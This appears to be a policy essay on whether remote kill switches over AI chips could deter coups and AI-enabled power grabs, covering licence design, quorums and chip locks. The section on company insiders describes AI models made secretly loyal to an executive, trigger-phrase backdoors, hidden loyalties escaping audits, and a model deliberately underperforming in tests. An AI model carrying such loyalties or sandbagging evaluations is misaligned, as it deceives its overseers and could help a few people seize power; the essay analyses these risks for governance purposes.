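Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger signed a defence pact in September 2023 and announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, which they accused of inhumane sanctions and of serving foreign powers. A month later ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions on Niger, partly in the hope of keeping all three, but they left in January 2025. Their rulers have each since given themselves about five more years in office, and ECOWAS can no longer suspend the three countries or appeal to a treaty they have renounced.

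This comes close to the single-use pattern, but ECOWAS had also punished Guinea, which stayed. The three juntas seem to have left because they faced both sanctions and a threat of invasion at a time when they could turn to each other and Russia for security.

They also gave up less by leaving than it might seem. ECOWAS asked its members to keep recognising the three countries' passports and trading with them on the old terms, because a closed border would have hurt traders and migrants on both sides. A host that broke with its only supplier of advanced chips could not count on similar treatment.

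## Which power grabs could the threat still deter?

Nigeria's power cut failed against the junta in Niger because the men guarding the president did not need the grid. A usurper who relied on AI instead of soldiers would be more exposed to a shutdown. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how such a person might take power with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They considered the AI of early 2025 far below that level, so their account is a forecast.

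### How AI could help a small group seize power

Even a dictator depends on people who could refuse to serve him. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law against a parliament that his opponents controlled, and several army commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. AI systems in the commanders' place would have refused only if somebody had trained them to.

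A leader might therefore want soldiers and officials that obey him alone. He often commands the armed forces, at least formally, so he has a respectable reason to ask for military robots that follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys such robots during a confrontation with a rival power. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. In some situations, the robots will carry out illegal orders.

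AI systems could also serve someone in secret. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of her engineers with AI systems that do what she asks. She tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to her. That model builds the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually the army buys drones designed by a later generation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for her in this way, but may gain both soon. A cruder version, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour, is already feasible.

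Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. A company has good reasons to restrict a model that can hack or design weapons, but the restrictions may not bind its own executives or the head of state. According to Forethought's post on government AI, a recent executive order already gives parts of the American government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. People with sole access to much stronger systems could hack the army's robots, build weapons in secret, or plan a campaign of propaganda and legal manoeuvres that no one could counter.

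Forethought recommends a remote off-switch on every autonomous weapon, which would stop the weapons directly. A kill switch over data centres is less direct, because a drone can carry its own chip and running a few hundred copies of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Whoever holds the data-centre switch therefore has the most power over plotters while they are still preparing.

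### Five questions about a power grab

The holder will act if the harm it expects to prevent exceeds its losses from acting, including the value of the switch it gives up. The plotters will hold back if the damage they expect from a shutdown outweighs what they hope to gain. For any particular grab, both comparisons depend on the answers to five questions:

- Can the holder see the grab in time?
- Does the grab need compute that the holder can stop?
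- Would its success do the holder great harm?
- Would the switch survive if the holder did nothing?
- Would a shutdown hurt the plotters, or mainly the public?

Historical evidence covers some kinds of power grab much better than others. Powell and Thyne's widely used list of coups includes only "illegal and overt attempts" by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leader. Of the five cases below, only the sudden coup clearly fits this definition. A president who closes parliament is already the sitting leader, and a company executive who takes power in secret is neither part of the state nor acting openly.

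### A sudden coup run on large data centres

*A general commands ten thousand armed drones and a system that tracks every phone in the capital. Both depend on models that run in three large data centres. One night the drones surround parliament, the tracking system identifies the officers most likely to resist, and the general announces a new government.*

The holder would know about this coup within hours and would not doubt that it was illegal. The general would also want to remove a foreign switch as soon as he could, so the holder would gain little by waiting to use it. The harm the general could do to the holder depends on the host country. Forethought fears that coup leaders in the country that leads in AI could eventually control the rest of the world, but a general in a country with three data centres and no AI industry could not.

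The main difficulty is that a coup can be decided before the licences expire. A general who strikes just after renewing three-day licences can use his machines for up to three days, and the coups in Benin and Niger were largely decided within one day. He may not need many drones either, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

But a general who seizes power also has to govern afterwards. If he relies on AI to watch the population and to replace officials who resign, he will need the data centres every day for years. A shutdown in the first week would leave him in charge of a state he could not run. The threat could deter a general who understood this, but probably not one who had enough loyal soldiers and officials to manage without AI. Real coups support the point about speed, but the rest is untested because nobody has yet governed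 a country mainly through AI.

### A self-coup under emergency powers

*Two months before an election that the president expects to lose, hackers black out half the country. He blames a foreign government, declares an emergency, postpones the vote and suspends the constitutional court. AI systems in the interior ministry prepare charges against hundreds of opposition politicians in a weekend.*

Asia Times counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. According to The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup*, a reprint of the same article, only a quarter of the attempts in democracies involved an emergency declaration like Yoon's. More than half targeted the courts or the legislature, and about 40% targeted an election or its winner. A treaty that made an emergency declaration the trigger for a shutdown would therefore miss most self-coups, while one that named attacks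 on courts, legislatures and elections would cover about nine in ten.

A holder can usually see a self-coup, but it may still hesitate to use the switch. The president has every reason to leave the switch in place for now, so the holder may save it for something worse. He has also told his people that foreigners attacked the country, and a foreign shutdown would look like a second attack.

The holder has the best chance of deterring a self-coup in the first days, while officers and judges are still choosing sides. The army's support usually decides whether a self-coup succeeds, and failure can ruin the leader. Yoon gave up after about six hours, then lost his office and stood trial for insurrection. A threatened shutdown would add to the doubts of an officer who already feared a trial. Once the army and the courts have submitted, the president no longer faces prison if he fails, and the threat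 probably won't deter him. Past self-coups support these claims about the army and the courts, but none of them depended on AI, so we can only guess what a shutdown would add.

### Gradual erosion

*In her first year, a prime minister has an AI system check every tax return in the country, but her officials prosecute only donors to the opposition. In the second, she replaces retiring civil servants with AI systems that put her office's instructions first. In the third, her office takes over the electoral register. In the fourth, a court with several new judges lets her run for another term.*

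People call this approach salami tactics, and it works against any threat that has a threshold. Suppose the prime minister takes ten steps, each of which does the holder 10 points of harm. Suppose also that a shutdown does the holder 10 points of harm and has an even chance of reversing one step. The shutdown then prevents only 5 points of harm on average, so the holder is right to let each step pass. It ends up with 100 points of harm, even though it would have acted against a single grab of that size.

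Many of the steps would also be legal. In 2017, Bolivia's courts allowed the president, Evo Morales, to run again. The researchers quoted by Asia Times left this out of their 46 cases because the courts had approved it. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counts 147 self-coups worldwide between 1950 and 2022 and excludes another 90 incidents that did not fully meet his criteria. He could take years over such judgements and knew how each incident ended, whereas the holder of a kill switch would have to decide sooner and without knowing the outcome.

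AI could make some steps in a power grab invisible to foreign governments. Forethought points out that governments already have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a prime minister can enforce an old law only against her opponents, without passing a new one that a foreign embassy would notice.

The holder could promise to consider the steps together and act after, say, three named institutions have lost their independence. The leader would then stop at two, or weaken all of them without abolishing any. The threat might still discourage her from taking the last step and cancelling elections, but it would do little to prevent the earlier ones. This conclusion is fairly well supported, because democracy clauses have failed in the same way. For example, West African governments did nothing about President Condé's third term in Guinea.

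### A covert grab by company insiders

*The chief executive who made her company's models secretly loyal to her now supplies the police, the tax office and the air force. Her AI systems do good work for all of them. One morning they stop taking orders from anyone else.*

Until that morning, the holder of the kill switch has nothing to react to. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testers missed hidden loyalties in small models when they didn't know whom the models served, and rarely found them even when they did. Screening the training data did reveal them. A foreign government would normally see even less than these testers. When Forethought published its report, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. A secretly loyal model might also deliberately do badly in tests. An executive who expects no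 one to notice puts the chance of a shutdown near zero, so even a terrible punishment wouldn't deter her.

In other respects the switch suits this case well. She needs a great deal of compute to train each generation of models, and the holder could shut down the data centres that supply it. The country's legitimate government would also be one of her victims. If the government found out and asked for help, it would have little reason to remove the locks afterwards, so the holder might still have its switch after a shutdown.

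But a government that is still in control doesn't need foreign help, since it can send the police to cut the power. The foreign switch would matter if she already controlled the police, and by then her AI systems might have helped design the latest chips and weakened the locks. The threat could hardly deter her while she remained hidden, but a better chance of being found out might. Forethought recommends giving auditors access to training data and sharing information about the use of compute with several outside parties, including allied countries where possible. The experiments on small models support the point about detection, while the other parts of this verdict rest on argument.

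### One member takes over a joint AI project

*Nine countries have built AGI together. A week after the first successful tests, American troops occupy the project's data centres in the United States and send the foreign staff home. The president says that national security leaves him no choice.*

MacAskill proposed kill switches for this case in his Forethought plan. The partners would see the troops and have a great deal to lose. They could not save the switch for later, because the Americans would start removing it that day. Their threat to use it would therefore be easy to believe, unless they were too afraid of losing American military protection.

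The plan would also leave the eight partners in a strong position after a shutdown. They could decrypt the model and carry on in their own half of the data centres without the Americans. MacAskill thinks being able to pause AI development for even a few months could be hugely valuable. If so, a shutdown might be worthwhile for the partners even if the United States overcame it after three months.

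It is much less clear that the threat would deter an American president. He might hope for lasting dominance over every other country, and failure would probably not send him to prison, because many Americans would see the seizure as patriotic. With so much to gain and so little to lose, he would be deterred only if a shutdown were nearly certain to happen and succeed. The locks would also have to cover American companies' own chips, not just the project's. Otherwise the troops could copy the readable weights from a running data centre and move them to unlocked machines. Deterring a president would be the best use of a foreign kill switch if the locks were very strong and widespread, but with ordinary locks the partners might delay the United States and would not deter it. This reasoning is untested, since no such project exists.

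The table compares the five cases.

| | Sudden coup | Self-coup | Gradual erosion | Company insiders | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder see it in time? | Yes, but it has only hours | Usually | Only with hindsight | No | Yes |
| Does it need compute the holder can stop? | More to govern than to win | In part | In part | Yes | Yes, if all large sites have locks |
| Is the harm to the holder large? | If the host leads in AI | Depends on the host | Small at each step | Yes | Very |
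| Would the switch survive if unused? | No | For a while | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Whom does a shutdown hurt most? | A general who governs by AI | The public | The public | The company and its customers | The host state |
| **Could the threat deter it?** | **If the general cannot govern without AI** | **In the first days** | **Only the last step** | **Hardly, while it is secret** | **Only with very strong locks** |
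| What the verdict rests on | Real coups for speed, otherwise argument | Past self-coups, but none that used AI | Past erosion and democracy clauses | Tests on small models, otherwise argument | Argument |

### How little compute is enough?

All these verdicts assume that the plotters have no other compute. They may need little. Suppose that one chip can run one AI worker as capable as a human official, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Forethought estimates that an AI system works about five times as many hours a year as a person, because it can run around the clock. A thousand unlocked chips could then do the work of 5,000 officials and fit in 125 ordinary servers. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989. On the same assumptions, about 18,000 chips could replace them, which is less than a fifth of the number in a single large data centre.

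The usurper would also need a copy of a good model, but he could make one before seizing power. A shutdown would stop him from training anything better, so his copy would fall behind foreign models. That would matter in a war with a foreign power, but much less against his own citizens, who would have lost most of their AI in the same shutdown.

A robotic factory may need a data centre to design its drones and coordinate production, but the holder of the kill switch cannot recall drones that have already left the factory. The holder would have to shut down the data centre while the usurper was still building his force, when the evidence against him was weakest.

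### Acting before the switch is ready

Plotters who fear a shutdown may act before one becomes possible. If a law required locks in all new chips from a certain date, they could seize power before that date or buy as many unlocked chips as possible while it was still legal.

This would not always leave the host worse off. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, and a hurried one should fail more often than one with years of preparation. Suppose two of ten potential plotters would have acted in five years, when AI gave them a 90% chance of success, but the deadline makes four of them act now, each with a 40% chance. The expected number of successful coups falls slightly, from 1.8 to 1.6. But the number of attempts doubles, because the deadline tempts two people who would otherwise never have tried, and failed coups kill people too. To avoid prompting early attempts, a holder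 would have to introduce the locks quietly over many years, as chips were routinely replaced, and accept having no switch in the meantime.

### Hospitals on the same chips

If hospitals, banks and water companies come to run on AI, a shutdown will hurt them before it hurts a general with his own servers. People could die because an ambulance service had lost its dispatch system, and the usurper would make sure the holder's voters saw the pictures. He could also deliberately move hospital systems into the same data centres as his police, much as armies have placed guns beside schools. Investigators would struggle to prove his motive, because sharing machines is also cheaper.

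The holder could renew the licences of chips that serve hospitals and stop the rest, but the same chips can be used to analyse X-rays or intercepted messages. If the holder spared 5,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, the usurper could take them for himself, and by the estimate above they would give him the equivalent of 25,000 officials. An exemption large enough to protect the hospitals might therefore also let him run a police state. Inspectors could check how the spared chips were being used, but only if the usurper let them in.

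A host that kept paper records and trained staff to work without AI would suffer less from a shutdown. These preparations would make a foreign threat more believable, because the holder of the kill switch would expect a shutdown to kill fewer people, but they would also help a usurper survive one. No country has gone through a shutdown of this kind, so nobody knows how many people it would harm.

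### False alarms and deceived holders

Power grabs are rare, so even a good warning sign will usually be wrong. Suppose that one host in a hundred suffers an AI-assisted grab each year, and that a sign such as troops arriving at a data centre appears in nine of ten years with a grab but also in one of every twenty years without one. In 10,000 country-years, the sign would appear in 90 years with a grab and 495 without. A holder that saw it should therefore put the chance of a grab at only 15%, well below the 64% that the holder in the earlier example needed before it would risk a valuable switch. A second sign of the same quality, if independent of the first, would raise the chance to about 77%. But waiting for a second sign takes time, and a careful usurper would try not to give one.

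Even specialists need a few days to determine whether a coup has succeeded. When Powell and Thyne added a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their list, they allowed themselves up to a week to record its outcome.

Some people would also want to trick the holder into carrying out the threat. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state carries out a cyberattack on his own country and blames a foreign power to justify an emergency. Officers planning an ordinary coup might similarly forge orders in which the president tells the army to arrest parliament, send the forgeries to the holder of a kill switch, and ask for a shutdown to save democracy. If the holder believed the officers, it would switch off the elected government's AI systems on the morning of the coup. AI makes forgeries like the Honduran president's resignation letter much easier to produce.

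This risk, more than the hospitals, may be the best reason for a holder to respond only to visible acts, such as soldiers inside a parliament building, and not to leaked documents.

### What the threat can still do

The strongest argument for the threat is how much plotters would have to do to escape it. Forethought expects many potential usurpers to be opportunists, who will act only if power happens to be within reach. A minister whose AI workforce runs on locked chips is not in that position, because he first has to get independent compute. For anything beyond a few hundred servers, he needs money, a building, a power connection and people to install the machines, any of whom could talk. Forethought points out in its post on government AI that takeovers usually depend on secrecy, because too many people would oppose them if they knew. A small reserve of compute would escape notice, but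 the minister would need a large one to replace the whole civil service.

A shutdown could also give the usurper's opponents at home some time. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience may stop working once AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. If the chips stop for three months, the usurper needs the strikers again. The political scientists Dahl and Gleditsch argue that a coup is more likely to lead to democracy when it happens during mass protests, because the regime then faces pressure from inside and outside at once. They studied coups in general, though, not shutdowns. Research on popular resistance to coups is also thin, and Zunes (2016) complains that most of the literature concentrates on generals and palace intrigue instead.

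The threat might help even if nobody ever carries it out. A leader who thinks foreigners could turn off his AI systems next week has to keep enough officials, police officers and soldiers to run the country without those systems. These people can refuse an order, as the South Korean commanders did, and he cannot dismiss them all until he is sure his chips will keep running.

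## Could a switch be designed to survive being used?

Whether a host can replace its locked chips after a shutdown depends mostly on who else sells chips, which no switch design will change. But a better design could make the host less eager to replace them and stop the holder from using up its switch by mistake.

### Licences that run out

If chips need a licence that expires, the switch's holder can carry out its threat by not renewing the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes expiring licences as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. Refusing a licence leaves the chips undamaged, so a new one can restart them once the dispute is over.

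The drawback is that any failure in the system then has the same effect as a refusal. A cut cable would stop the chips, and Petrie warns that they would never run again if someone destroyed every copy of the signing key. If a cut cable shuts down a host's hospital systems, the host has much the same reason to replace its chips as if a political decision had shut them down, so an accident can use up a switch that works only once.

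Longer licences make accidents rarer but shutdowns slower. Suppose the link between host and holder fails four times a year, and the host always keeps a full allowance in its chips. Suppose also that the failures last a day on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short ones, a few long ones).

| Licence length, and wait for a shutdown | Accidental shutdowns |
|---|---|
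| 12 hours | 2.4 a year |
| 1 day | 1.5 a year |
| 3 days | One in 5 years |
| 7 days | One in about 270 years |

The last figure is too optimistic, because wars and earthquakes cause longer failures than this distribution allows. A licence short enough to interrupt a one-day coup would fail by accident more than once a year, while a week-long licence would give a general seven days to use the machines. Short licences also frighten the host government more. If its machines are always 12 hours from stopping, it will look for others even if nothing goes wrong.

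The holder could issue month-long licences in calm times and day-long ones in a crisis. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a similar approach for the software updates that their proposed chips must install to keep working. The updates might last a month at first, longer once the software is stable, and less if AI starts to develop very fast. But the holder could not recall a month-long licence, so plotters who saw the change to day-long licences coming would have up to a month to act.

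It could also renew month-long licences every week, so that a missed renewal would leave about three weeks for repairs or negotiations. Petrie and colleagues propose early renewal for voluntary commitments between states, because it warns the others when one is about to back out. Early renewal would suit a slow dispute with an elected government much better than a coup.

None of these versions helps if the host can forge licences, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists as a key risk. A successful forger would have good reason to keep requesting real licences, so the holder might keep relying on a switch that no longer worked.

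### Slowing the chips instead of stopping them

A smaller punishment might leave more trust intact. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which chips fall to 1% of their normal performance when the licence runs out. Intel On Demand, which lets customers unlock extra features on processors they already own, is a commercial precedent. The holder of a switch could also halve the speed of all the chips or stop a single site, to show that it was serious before using the switch in full.

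These measures warn the usurper, who can then buy unlocked chips. He also decides which uses to cut. If the holder halves his compute and his police need a third of it, he can keep the police running at full speed and make universities and hospitals wait. Even the 1% setting might not stop him. A hundred thousand chips at 1% do as much work as a thousand at full speed, which by the earlier estimate equals the work of 5,000 officials, though each answer would take a hundred times as long.

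Petrie and colleagues propose limiting what the chips can do rather than how fast they run. After a licence expired, a chip would fall back on a "baseline ruleset", which would always allow certain computing that governments consider safe. It might permit specific models that the authorities had already approved. A hospital could then keep analysing X-rays with an approved model, but the usurper could not use the same chips to run a model that reads intercepted messages. This would protect hospitals better than exempting whole chips. It would fail if the approved list included a general-purpose model, because such a model can write police files as easily as medical notes and a chip cannot detect who benefits from its work.

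The baseline would also allow any computing on a cluster too small to train a dangerous model. That suits Petrie and colleagues' aim of governing the most advanced AI development, but it is a serious gap in a defence against usurpers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. Such a cluster is of little use in a large training run but can run a finished language model efficiently. If the baseline allowed clusters of that size, a general could divide his data centre into hundreds of them and lose little of his ability to run models.

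Aarne and Petrie consider a veto that covers only the chips used for AI research, leaving those that run finished models under the baseline. Hosts would fear this much less, since their hospitals and banks would keep working. This narrower veto could restrain an executive who needs to train each new generation of secretly loyal models, or a country that has seized a joint project. It would not stop a general who already has the model he needs.

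### How many holders should have to agree?

A holder that needs other governments' consent is less likely to misuse the switch. How much this helps depends on how many refusals it takes to stop the chips. Suppose each government decides independently, with a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a licence in a year without a power grab and a 20% chance of failing to refuse one in a real grab.

| Who can stop the chips | False shutdown in a quiet year | Switch still unused after ten quiet years | Real grab missed |
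|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 8% | 0.03% |
| Three of five together | 0.1% | 99% | 6% |

If any one of five governments can stop the chips, the switch will almost never miss a grab, but one of them will probably waste it within ten years. Requiring three refusals works better than having a single holder on every measure. The advantage shrinks if the governments share intelligence, because they are then more likely to make the same mistakes. If all five decide alike half the time, a group that needs three refusals will shut down a quiet host in 2.6% of years and miss 13% of real grabs, which is still better than a single holder. These figures don't account for each government's temptation to let the others take the blame.

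Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite arrangement, in which the chips stop only if every one of several major states refuses a licence. This protects the host very well against abuse. With five states and the same probabilities, however, it would miss 67% of real grabs, since a usurper would need a licence from only one of them.

Agreement also takes time. If the five governments need one, two, three, four and five days to decide, the first refusal can come after one day, but the third only after three. With three-day licences, the chips would stop on the sixth day if three refusals were required, instead of the fourth if one were enough. No one has settled what should happen when a government doesn't answer, which Ansari lists as an open question. If silence counts as refusal, a cabinet crisis that keeps one government from answering would bring another country closer to a shutdown.

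### Rules the host has accepted

A host might tolerate a shutdown more easily if it had agreed beforehand to what would trigger one, because the shutdown would then resemble a court enforcing a contract more than an attack. The holder would publish its triggers, an independent body would confirm that one had occurred, and the host would know what it had to do to get its licences back.

Speed is the main difficulty, because a panel of foreign judges might need weeks to confirm the trigger. The holders could therefore refuse licences at once for, say, seven days, then resume renewals unless the panel had confirmed it, so that a mistaken refusal would end automatically. The usurper could keep the judges out of the country, but they could establish from abroad that soldiers were occupying parliament.

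Restoring access to compute matters at least as much as the trigger, because the prospect of it gives the usurper's followers a reason to abandon him and his successors a reason to keep the locks. Restoration should depend on acts, such as releasing prisoners and letting parliament meet, rather than promises such as the election timetable of Mali's junta. The switch's holder could begin with licences of a few days and lengthen them as the institutions recovered. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that a state that has broken an AI agreement could regain trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time.

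Holders would also have to monitor each other, because one of them might publicly condemn the usurper while secretly supplying him with licences. A licence proves that somebody signed it, but it is harder to prove that a government has not signed one. Aarne and Petrie discuss this problem for software updates and suggest keeping each government's signing key in a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs.

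Even good rules have a limited effect, because the usurper's predecessor accepted them and the usurper never did. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had signed treaties that provided for sanctions, but their juntas withdrew. Published rules are more likely to reassure the government that follows a failed coup, and other hosts wondering whether they will be next.

### Switches that point both ways

Host and holder could each have a switch over the other's compute. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto of this kind, in which rival blocs could each disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding licences. The veto is meant to let a country that is falling behind demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. They don't expect the blocs to use it often, and they compare it to a less explosive form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

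This addresses the host's fear of abuse, since a holder that expects retaliation won't shut down a partner over tariffs. It also gives the host a reason to keep its locked chips, because if it removed them, the other side would remove its own. But the threat of retaliation protects a usurper as well as an elected government. In the earlier example, a holder about to lose its switch would accept a loss of 10 points to prevent 50 points of harm. If the usurper could retaliate by shutting down the holder's compute, inflicting a further loss of 60 points, the holder would do nothing.

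Whether such an arrangement would last depends on how much each side wants to win. Aarne and Petrie model an AI agreement between two rival blocs, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each and losing a renewed race is worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and *p* the chance that the bloc that breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Neither gains by breaking it as long as

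*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement is stable if *p* is below 0.74. These values describe fairly cautious governments. A leader who valued world domination at five times the status quo would break the agreement for a 23% chance of winning.

The worst failure would be for one country to secretly find a way around the locks on its own chips. It could then refuse licences for everyone else's and be the only country with working AI. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make some major states reject an agreement based on binding locks.

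### What has been built

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware in April 2026. The table shows the ratings that matter most for a kill switch.

| Mechanism | How far along it was |
|---|---|
| Closing a customer's cloud account | In use |
| Remote proof of a chip's identity and software, using commercial security features | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research, no working prototype |
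| Remote slowing or disabling when a licence expires | Needs research, and political acceptance is speculative |
| Licences that several governments must sign | A concept, with no prototype |

Quorums and mutual switches are still only proposals, and so is the locked chip they would depend on. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of control, then four more years to get it into enough machines, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of the design by Petrie and colleagues. They thought engineers could develop and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early ones may have to compromise on security.

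Aarne and Petrie's design puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which checks everything that goes in or out. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip. Governments that distrust one another would all have to trust this device, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough. They recommend a public design in which the engineers justify every choice, so that nobody can easily hide a weakness.

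If that is not enough, two blocs could each build a checking processor, and the chip would work only when both gave the same result. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10%. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Where the United States is the host, this would spare its allies from relying on enclosures made by American companies. But Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc supply the other's checking processor, since a deliberate flaw in it could be a second, hidden kill switch.

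Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political rather than technical. Many states will refuse to give anyone that much power over them, and nobody has worked out in detail how to divide the power among several countries.

### Promising not to use the switch

A threat works only if the people it is aimed at can avoid the punishment by behaving well. Let *a* be the chance that a shutdown comes even if the plotters give up. In that case they lose *a* × *D* by doing nothing, and the threat deters them only when

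*c* × (*q* × (*G* + *F*) + *D*) − *a* × *D* > *G*.

Suppose *G*, *F* and *D* are all 100 and *q* is 0.5. If the holder never shuts down an innocent host, a credibility of just over 0.5 is enough to deter the plotters. If it does so half the time, the required credibility rises to 0.75, and if a shutdown is certain whatever the plotters do, no level of credibility will deter them. Elected governments would make similar calculations, and the less they trusted the holder, the sooner they would start to replace their chips. The holder therefore needs to make a believable promise to use the switch only in narrow cases.

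Chavez has drafted such a promise for the United States. Under the draft, Washington could cut off a trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or stealing model weights. It would normally have to give notice, name its legal authority and let the partner fix the problem first, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Throttling or a supervised handover would come before a full cut-off, and AI systems for essential services would keep running. Under the existing rules, by contrast, Washington can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

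The proposal mainly protects American technology, and its listed reasons do not include seizing power. A foreign check on power grabs would need to add that reason. It would also need to give very short notice, or a usurper would use the time to prepare.

The United Arab Emirates has the closest thing to such a promise today. After a meeting on 26 March 2026, the State Department committed to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The National (2026) reported that the chip agreements remained "ironclad". In return, the Emirati company G42 is giving its American partners a continuous view of the American chips in the country, according to the UAE Embassy.

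The first chips arrived in May. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," the Emirati ambassador said in Washington, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). The remark is weak evidence that the promise prevented hedging, because an ambassador who wants more chips would say that anyway, and his country had no equally good supplier to turn to.

Washington has since gone further, and the Emirati government, G42 and American companies in the country no longer need export licences for AI chips, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents this as thanks for military help. If so, the Emirates' better access depends on the goodwill of whichever administration is in office, and the next one could withdraw it. The promise also covers only the supply of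 chips, not whether those already installed can be shut down.

Chavez describes the general problem as "permanent power, temporary restraint". The laws that allow cut-offs stay in force until Congress repeals them, but a president can cancel a predecessor's promise in a day. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office. Chavez would start with written commitments in government-backed export deals and later put them into law. A law is harder to undo, but the government that passed it can still repeal it, and anyone who seized power in the country holding the switch could ignore it. Repeating a promise in public makes it embarrassing to break, but a quorum may be the better safeguard because several governments would have to break their word at the same time.

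A government can also give up the means of breaking its promise, as the United States did with GPS. It used to deliberately degrade the civilian signal, which could cause position errors of up to 100 metres. It stopped in 2000, but the satellites could still do it, so foreign users had to trust the United States not to start again. In 2007 it decided to build its future satellites without the feature, so a president who wanted it back would have to design and launch new ones. The European Union built its own navigation system, Galileo, anyway, partly because the United States could still jam GPS in a particular region.

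The holder of a kill switch cannot remove it entirely and still use it as a threat, but it could permanently give up part of its power. If the chips always allowed approved medical models to run, and nobody could change that setting, hospitals would not have to rely on any foreign government's goodwill. The holder would keep its veto over everything else. It could never remove an approved model that turned out to be dangerous, so it would have to get the list right the first time.
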